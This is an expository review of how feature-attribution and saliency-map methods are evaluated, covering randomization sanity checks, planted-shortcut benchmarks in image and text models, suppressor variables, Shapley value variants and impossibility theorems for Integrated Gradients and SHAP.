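Two years before the birds-and-dogs experiment, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. The output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without a neural network, closely resembles some saliency maps. So a map that outlines a bird is not evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

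The first test randomizes the weights. The researcher computes a map for a trained network, then replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top down, recomputing the map after each layer until no learned weights remain. For a model that is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights produce a new map. A map that stays the same throughout can't help anyone find out what the network learned.

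In the second test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it classifies more than 95% of them correctly, which it can do only by memorising the labels. Unlike label reassignment, this test adds no feature that indicates the new labels. The maps from this network should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network was trained on real or random diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

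Gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives much cleaner maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, both methods' maps stayed essentially unchanged on every network and dataset, even when all the weights were random.

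Adebayo and colleagues got different results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depending on whether they kept the plus and minus signs when comparing maps. When they ignored the signs, the ranking of the pixels stayed similar and the bird in the image remained visible after they had randomized many layers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from a baseline. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit appears in every map.

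Sarpong and Commey treat the two tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. The defenders go further and argue that a sound method can fail them.

### What a failed randomization test means

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Sundararajan and Taly in which Integrated Gradients passes the weight test when the signs of its attributions are kept. This agrees with the 2018 measurements. The failure therefore came from discarding the signs, although maps displayed without them still hardly depend on the weights.

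Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the failures to the test images. A trained network responds to a handwritten digit because the digit determines the answer, but a random network may also respond to it because the image contains no other object. Both maps then highlight the digit, so they look alike even though the trained network's map is correct. Photographs with a single centred object could cause the same problem.

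In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the comparison over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the same image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

$S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. If $\Lambda$ is far from zero, the map depends on the network.

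They designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should attend to different things:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave a clearly different map for this network than for a random one.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
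- They paired small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended only on the first group of objects. A network with about 77% accuracy produced maps that highlighted the espresso, while the maps of a random network highlighted both.

Gradient and guided backpropagation did equally well on all of these, so guided backpropagation evidently does more than detect edges. But Yona and Greenfeld judge the maps from examples and report no scores. On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation may still produce much the same map whether or not the network has learned anything. Yang and Kim had found a similar weakness in their tests with pasted dogs. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but think the test may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

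Binder and colleagues find a problem in how researchers measure the change between maps. A common measure is the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares two maps patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k + 2m_1m_2}{k + m_1^2 + m_2^2}\times\frac{k' + 2c}{k' + v_1 + v_2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages of the two patches, $v_1$ and $v_2$ their variances, $c$ their covariance, and $k$ and $k'$ small constants. Low similarity after randomization counts as a good result, but two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get almost the best possible result. Suppose the averages are equal, both variances are 1 and $k'$ is 0.01. Two noise maps then have a similarity of about 0.005, while two maps with a covariance of 0.5 have a similarity of about 0.50. A method that ignored the network and output random numbers would do best on this test. Gradients in deep networks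 resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized, because the network keeps some of its behaviour. Such a network computes $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of plain lake surface, $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. Strong signals also tend to stay strong under random weights. A unit might receive two groups with the same number of inputs, where the values in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

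Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers in ResNet-34, a standard image network with such connections, and found that the logits before and after randomization were clearly correlated. If randomizing a layer hardly changes the output, a map that changes completely is more suspect than one that stays similar.

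This defence is strongest when only some of the layers are random. When all of them are random, no intact lower layers remain to preserve the map, yet guided backpropagation's maps still stayed the same. Binder and colleagues also note that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) beat the gradient methods in a test that replaces important patches with blurred copies. This support is weaker than it may seem, because the winner of such a test can depend on what replaces the patches. Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing a network should change its explanations, and they accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check, but they reject ranking methods by how much their maps change.

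The dispute has influenced recent practice, but papers still run the weight test differently. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the test but deliberately omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the test to a new method, SplitLRP, by randomizing the last three layers of an image network. Two of the paper's measures give similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00, which would be a clear failure, while SSIM gives 0.45 to 0.56.

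Other measures can mislead in the opposite direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps from its built-in explanation method before and after randomization, so the maps seem almost identical. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlap by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places. A report that a method passed or failed is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

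### Questions about coloured shapes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built a test that establishes which pixels a map should highlight, which randomization tests do not do. Some attributions did well on it. Their dataset has 10,000 computer-generated images, each with 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The shapes vary in colour, material and size, and often overlap. A network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

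The question determines which object matters, so the correct map for the same image changes with the question. This makes the test harder for a method that only outlines objects. The test includes 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones involving comparison, counting or position. The network answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues compared ten methods on the correctly answered questions, using mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the right pixels, much like Attr%. Rank accuracy is the share of the top-scoring pixels that lie on the object, counting only as many pixels as the object contains.

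| Method | Mass on target object | Rank accuracy on target object | Mass on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
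| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

This nearly reverses the 2018 results, in which Gradient and Grad-CAM passed and the two guided methods failed. It also contradicts the poor ROAR results of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Arras and colleagues suspect that both earlier tests changed the network too much, because they scrambled its weights or trained a new one.

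The result for guided backpropagation is especially hard for its critics to explain. About four fifths of the attribution it puts on objects (0.58 out of 0.72) goes to the one object in the question. An edge detector could not single out that object, because it never receives the question.

The scores rise with the network's confidence. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers that the network gave a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Some of the attribution that misses the target may therefore reflect the network's real uncertainty between objects. Grad-CAM did better on large objects, with a rank accuracy of 0.55, but its mass accuracy on them was still only 0.29.

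The test has no planted feature, so it is valid only if the network uses the object in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02. Shadows are still a problem, because the network could use a shadow to recognise a shape and the test would count attribution there as wrong.

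The choice of settings is the more serious weakness. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored best on this same benchmark. Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 when the baseline is the average colour of the images, which is grey, but 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors used. The method multiplies by the difference between image and baseline, so a grey baseline brings the scores of the grey background close to zero, whatever the network does. That helps to explain the 0.97 for all objects, but it can't explain why the method gives the target higher scores than the other objects.

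SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and 5% noise. With at most 100 copies and at least 10% noise, which is closer to what its inventors advise, its mass accuracy fell by at least 0.10 and it was hardly better than the plain gradient. LRP also has several rules for splitting the score, and one that had worked well on text performed very poorly here when applied to every layer.

The settings did carry over from the simple questions to the complex ones. On the strictest version of the complex questions, LRP still scored 0.82, Integrated Gradients 0.67 and guided backpropagation 0.65. But both sets of questions used the same images and the same network. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that someone without the correct answers has no obvious way to choose the settings. Samek, one of Arras's co-authors, also co-invented LRP, the highest-scoring method.

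### Planted words in film reviews and comments

For text, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted the important features and ran each method in several settings. They invented words that did not occur in the original texts and used them to build three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One of two invented words appears, and it determines the label. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
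- **Token in context.** The same two words determine the label, but only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both words appear, and their order determines the label.

The last two imitate shortcuts that occur in real data. For example, film review classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the 3 alone does not show whether the review is positive or negative.

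Bastings and colleagues used three datasets: short film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with examples whose labels were determined solely by a shortcut in the text. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the word alone would not reveal the label.

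They trained bidirectional recurrent networks (LSTMs) and BERT models, which are transformers pretrained on a large amount of general text.

Two checks showed that the models used the shortcut. Every model reached at least 99.7% accuracy on new texts that all contained the shortcut, so it had learned the rule. Models trained on the original data reached 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Because a model might still use the original content where it agrees with the shortcut, Bastings and colleagues also tested texts whose original label was the opposite of the one the shortcut indicated, and got very similar results.

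A correct attribution should rank the planted words first. For a one-word shortcut, precision is the share of texts in which the top-ranked word is the planted one. For a two-word shortcut, it is the average share of the top two words that are planted. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the datasets and shortcuts.

| Method and setting | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
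|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

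The first two rows use the same gradient. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word has one slope per number, and the researcher must reduce these slopes to one score. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, while the mean lets positive and negative slopes cancel. For slopes of 3 and −4, the L2 norm is 5 and the mean is −0.5. On BERT, the L2 norm gives a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and 0.87 at worst. The mean never exceeds 0.45.

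Some researchers had dismissed the L2 norm because it gives only positive scores, which can't show which label a word supports. Bastings and colleagues think this preference for signed scores explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averaged gradients, found single planted words only 12% to 13% of the time. This is the defenders' best example because changing one setting makes an apparently useless method nearly perfect.

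Other settings also affect precision. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, replacing the all-zero baseline with the mask token raises precision on the single-word shortcut in long reviews from 0.59 to 0.99. Explaining the probability instead of the logit then lowers it to 0.80. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 makes little difference. LIME's precision on BERT for the ordered pair in long reviews rises from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000.

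These findings do not always reach the people who use the methods. *DBR* (2025), a technique for making language models rely less on shortcuts, finds the shortcut words using Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. It combines the slopes with an L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues did not try that norm with Integrated Gradients, so their test does not show whether this setup picks the right words.

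### How a user could choose a method

Critics of attribution methods can accept all these results and still object. The L2 gradient, the best method on BERT, is one of the worst on the LSTM. Its precision there is about 0.5 on all six two-word combinations, and it typically finds one planted word and misses the other. On the toxic comments, a reader would have to go through 26 words of the ranking on average to find both parts of the token-in-context shortcut.

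On the LSTM, gradient times input finds every planted word when the shortcut is a single word, but its precision drops to 0.35 on the two-word context shortcut in long reviews. A developer who tested it on single words would have good reason to trust it and would then miss half or more of a slightly more complicated shortcut. Attribution is meant to find shortcuts the developer doesn't know about, so the developer can't choose a method based on the type of shortcut.

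*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the same history for saliency maps and attention weights. A method first looks good in a simple demonstration, then fails a more careful test, and later tests contradict that result. In the end, users cannot tell which version of the method suits their task.

The defenders have a partial answer, because developers at least know what kind of model they are using. On BERT, the L2 gradient found all three types of shortcut, and Bastings and colleagues recommend it for detecting simple word combinations in that model. On the LSTM, Integrated Gradients with a placeholder baseline never fell below 0.71. But each result comes from a single training run, and the advice is useful only if it also holds for newer models of the same general kind.

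Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, provide evidence that it does not. Transformer models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the correct attribution was the verb's subject. The study compared gradient methods with three methods that divide the logit itself among the words: LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. LRP treats the attention weights as fixed, while AttnLRP also passes credit back through their calculation. ALTI-Logit traces credit through the attention layers but not through the layers between them. Each method's score is the share of sentences in which one of its two top-ranked tokens belonged to the subject.

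| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

The gradient ties for first place on BERT, which agrees with Bastings and colleagues, but it is barely better than random on Llama 3.2. ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP is best on Llama, and Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why. The subject is not a planted feature, and a model could also use a word such as "these" to predict a plural verb, so some of the lower scores may be unfair. But this flaw would not easily explain why AttnLRP finds the subject on Llama much more often than the gradient does.

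The same work describes a flawed test that made a method look worse than it is. An earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in the sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. On a measure of how high the marked subject ranks, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 with those labels and 0.81 with the right subjects marked. Arras and colleagues left out Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, partly because a user who doesn't know the correct answer has no criterion for choosing these methods' settings.

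In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight image networks, including convolutional networks and several types of vision transformer. The rankings from the convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to the transformers. Grad-CAM methods scored best on most networks when the test was whether the map fell inside a box around the object. A stricter check against the object's exact outline showed that much of this success came from the box test being too easy. Because the benchmark had no planted features, it can't show which maps were faithful, but it suggests that a ranking from one architecture is a poor guide to another.

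A developer would then have to plant shortcuts in the kind of model in use, as Bastings and colleagues propose. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this with GPT-2, using a subtler shortcut than an invented word. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in only 0.3% of the training set. On new positive reviews, the model's accuracy was 84% with the original actor's name and 54% with the name planted in negative reviews.

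To test the attributions, they took 1,000 positive reviews, inserted either the bad actor or a random name, and checked how well the scores separated the two. LIME did so better than Integrated Gradients. A new method, head-based token attribution, matched LIME on one measure of separation and beat it on another, with one pass through the model instead of 3,000. It selects the attention heads $H$ that push the output strongly towards one label, and scores each word by

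$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = \sum_{h\in H} a_i^{h}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\big(x_i W^{h}\big)$$

where $a_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $i$, $x_iW^h$ is the information that it would copy from there, and LD measures how far that information favours one label over the other. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the selected heads, the average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from 30 percentage points to 6.

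But they designed this method after studying how GPT-2 processes the planted names, and they do not know whether it works for other shortcuts. If a model processes a whole sentence properly and collects the result at the final full stop, the method could give the full stop the highest score.

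## The case that importance must be defined before it can be tested

A developer who plants a shortcut still has to decide what score each feature should get. So far "important" has mostly meant that the model uses the feature. Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin think that people who read attributions usually want to know whether a feature has anything to do with the label. A feature can meet one of these definitions and not the other, so a method can be right under one and wrong under the other. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that researchers should write down the question an explanation has to answer before they design or test a method. They criticize LIME because its inventors never defined which features it should highlight, which left the algorithm itself as the definition of importance.

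### A feature that helps but carries no information

Suppose that one measurement, $x_1$, contains a signal plus noise, that a second, $x_2$, records only the noise, and that the label is the signal:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad y = z$$

A classifier that received only $x_2$ could do no better than guess, since the noise is unrelated to the label. A classifier that received only $x_1$ would make mistakes when the noise was large. With both features, the perfect model is

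$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The model relies on $x_2$ to remove the noise, although $x_2$ contains no information about the label. This makes $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

The Gradient method gives the two features equal scores, because the weights are 1 and −1. Integrated Gradients can give the uninformative feature all the credit. Suppose the signal and the noise are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. When the signal is 1 and the noise is −1, $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -1$ and the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients then gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023; XAI stands for explainable AI) derives formulas for a more general version of this example and shows that most of the methods studied credit the suppressor. Setting $x_2$ to zero brings the noise back and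 makes the predictions worse, so a map that highlights $x_2$ also looks faithful in a deletion test.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted could conclude that age is a risk factor or that the model is faulty, and would be wrong either way. Similarly, a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be using it to remove a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with how well people work. Deleting the attribute would then make the predictions depend more on sex.

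Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. If a method gives feature $X_j$ a non-zero score, then $X_j$ must be statistically related to the label $Y$:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

A doctor checking a model against medical knowledge would want this property, but an engineer deciding which features to stop collecting would not, because the model depends on $x_2$.

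Even the phrase "the model uses $x_2$" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the output responds to the noise itself or to $x_2$, the number that records it. If the noise in the world changes from −1 to 1, both measurements rise by 2 and the output stays at 1. If someone edits only the recorded value of $x_2$ from −1 to 1, the output falls from 1 to −1.

Haufe and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that a method without the association property cannot reliably help anyone diagnose a model. If a second hospital's sensor for $x_2$ picks up different noise, the subtraction no longer works and accuracy falls, much as it would for a model that relied on a stamp. Someone looking for ways the model could break would want to see $x_2$ on the map.

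### Testing whether attributions mark informative features

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) turned the example into a benchmark of 8 by 8 pixel images. A signal that depends on the label appears in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the label appears in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner is therefore a suppressor, which a model can use to determine how much distractor to subtract from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest.

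They counted a map as correct if it marked only pixels related to the label. Their main score is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, and SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LRP gave the distractor-only corner much more importance than the signal-only corner. The best methods approached 1. One of these, called Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

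$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

In the two-feature example this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

The ranking depends on the definition Wilming and colleagues chose. If the question were what the classifier relies on, LRP would be right to mark the upper right corner. Pattern can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the X-ray network uses only the tissue. Because stamped images contain more tumours, the network's output still has a positive covariance with the stamp, so Pattern would report a shortcut the network had not learned. Two versions of the method for neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, also did very well, but their maps for one image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. Such maps seem to describe the training data more than the individual prediction.

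Pattern was designed for linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended it to others with a method called PatternLocal. Their small example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1 s_2)$$

The best decision function is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. Its slope for $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is rarely zero, so Gradient and LIME credit the suppressor. PatternLocal starts from a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as LIME's, with weights $w$. It then replaces each weight with a covariance, calculated over training examples near that input:

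$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\, w\cdot x)}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)}$$

For $x_3$, the contributions of the three features cancel and the score is zero, but this calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the three features vary almost independently, so the contributions no longer cancel and the scores are again proportional to $w$. The neighbourhood has to be fairly wide for the correction to work.

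Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images of Tetris-like shapes against noise. When the noise was smooth, neighbouring background pixels acted as suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on both nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was smooth, two simple edge detectors, which don't examine the model, matched or beat it. The edge detectors failed on brain scans whose artificial lesions had no sharp edges. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings by comparing its maps with the correct answers on validation images, which nobody could do for a real problem. PatternLocal needs training examples that resemble the input and are spatially aligned with it. Medical scans often meet this requirement, unlike holiday photographs.

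Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that checking each feature's relation to the label separately misses features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match. Each flip is independent of the label, but together they determine it. A method has to consider features jointly to find such cases, but then it again counts suppressors as important.

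Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and $U$ is noise. A reading of 133 fits a patient without diabetes who ate 120 grams, and equally a patient with diabetes who ate 20. Given the reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and Shapley values accordingly show carbohydrates as evidence against the disease. It would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

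Their remedy, cc-Shapley, calculates what each feature adds when the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. Carbohydrates then get a score of zero. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which data alone generally can't supply. A hospital that doesn't know about its stamp would probably leave it out of the diagram.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

The right way to fill in absent features for a Shapley value also depends on the question. The observational version keeps the correlations between features, and the interventional version breaks them. With $S$ for the visible features and $\bar S$ for the rest,

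$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Suppose a model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model ignores. The interventional version gives all the credit to $x_1$. The observational version gives half to each, because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational version still assigned it importance because it is correlated with the inputs, while the interventional version assigned it none.

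Chen and colleagues do not regard the credit for body mass index as a mistake. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to. On loan data, the interventional scores were much better at identifying changes that lowered the predicted risk of default. A biologist may care less about one model than about which genes matter. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational scores recovered more of the 40 because they also credited informative genes that the model had left out.

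Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer the observational one for risk management. Aas and colleagues object that breaking the correlations between features means running the model on combinations of values that never occur. The interventional version is more relevant for finding a shortcut in a particular network, because the observational one can assign importance to a stamp that the network doesn't use.

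### Correct attribution outside the planted region

Suppressors also complicate the test with planted features. One of the alterations that Zhou and colleagues use changes the brightness of part of a photograph. Suppose it dims the centre of every positive image, after the labels have been reassigned at random. A centre of medium brightness could be a bright scene that someone dimmed or a darker scene that nobody touched. The untouched surroundings help to decide between them. With $s$ for the brightness of the scene and $d$ for the amount of dimming,

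$$b_{\text{centre}} = s - d\,y, \qquad b_{\text{surround}} = s, \qquad b_{\text{surround}} - b_{\text{centre}} = d\,y$$

This is the suppressor example again, with the scene's brightness as the noise. Zhou and colleagues reason that all knowledge of the alteration is confined to the joint effective region, the area that the alterations could have changed. The surroundings are indeed useless by themselves. But they add information once the network has the centre:

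$$I(Y; X_{\text{out}}) = 0, \qquad I(Y; X_{\text{out}} \mid X_{\text{in}}) > 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A network that beats the accuracy ceiling must still use the centre, but it need not use only the centre.

The effect on the score could be large. If a network subtracts the average brightness of the centre from that of the surroundings, its slopes have the same absolute total in both areas, so a correct Gradient map would put only half of its attribution on the centre. A test that expected an Attr% close to 1 would count the other half as an error. The same objection applies to blurring and hue shifts, because a naturally soft or bluish centre is easier to recognise by comparison with the rest of the photograph.

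This does not apply to some planted features. An opaque watermark with a fixed design indicates the label by its presence or absence, whatever the scene behind it. An invented word does the same in a text. In these cases the planted region determines the label, so $I(Y; X_{\text{out}} \mid X_{\text{in}}) = 0$ and the surroundings add no information about it. In natural data a watermark could itself be a suppressor, as *Feature salience* (2026) notes, and attributions alone would not distinguish that from a shortcut. For doubtful cases, a researcher could train a second network on the centre alone. If it was as accurate as the first, the surroundings would be of little use and attribution to them would be hard to defend.

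### A theorem about Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Defining importance as reliance still leaves the term ambiguous, because a model can rely on a feature in different ways. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider how the output responds when one feature changes moderately around its present value. They prove that two popular properties of attribution methods do not help answer this question and may make it harder to answer.

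A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$, such as a black image or the training data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score as it would for $f_j$ alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

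Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone who has to choose between two hypotheses. For example, the output may stay the same when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, or it may change noticeably. The user sees the attributions and applies a rule, such as rejecting the first hypothesis when the score is above 0.1. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for any rule based on a complete and linear method,

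$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee more than coin tossing does.

The proof needs only models that depend on a single feature. For such a model, the two properties force the score to equal the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline. The baseline includes values far from $x$, where the model's behaviour can be changed without affecting its behaviour near $x$. Take two models that both output 1 at $x$, one flat around $x$ and the other steep. If both are changed far from $x$ so that their average output over the baseline is also 1, both get a score of zero. Other changes far from $x$ can give either model any other score, so the score can't be used to determine which model is flat near $x$ and which is steep.

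"No better than guessing" is therefore a statement about the worst case. It applies when the model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as neural networks of reasonable size. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour all the usual methods recover. The theorem also doesn't show that scores for a typical trained network are worthless, since training may rarely produce the awkward functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result, for models of the form $f(x) = a x^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the score and the slope differ in sign in at least a quarter of these models.

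They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP almost always performed close to guessing. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image result is weaker evidence than it seems because each feature was a single pixel, and a map could be poor at predicting the effect of one pixel but still highlight a watermark made up of hundreds.

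The theorem also leaves open how much the prediction would change if the stamp were absent. Integrated Gradients gives the exact change if the baseline is the same X-ray without the stamp. Only the stamp's pixels differ between the two images, so only they get scores, and those scores add up to the stamp's whole effect. But a user who has both images can get the same number by running the network on each and subtracting.

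### Querying the model directly

This is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Once the user has a precise question about the model's behaviour, the safest way to answer it is to change the input many times and record the output. They prove how well this works if there is a limit $L$ on how steep the model can be. Suppose the user wants to distinguish a model that never responds to a feature within a range of length $\delta$ from one that responds by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it. With $n$ random queries, there is a test that never raises a false alarm and has

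$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

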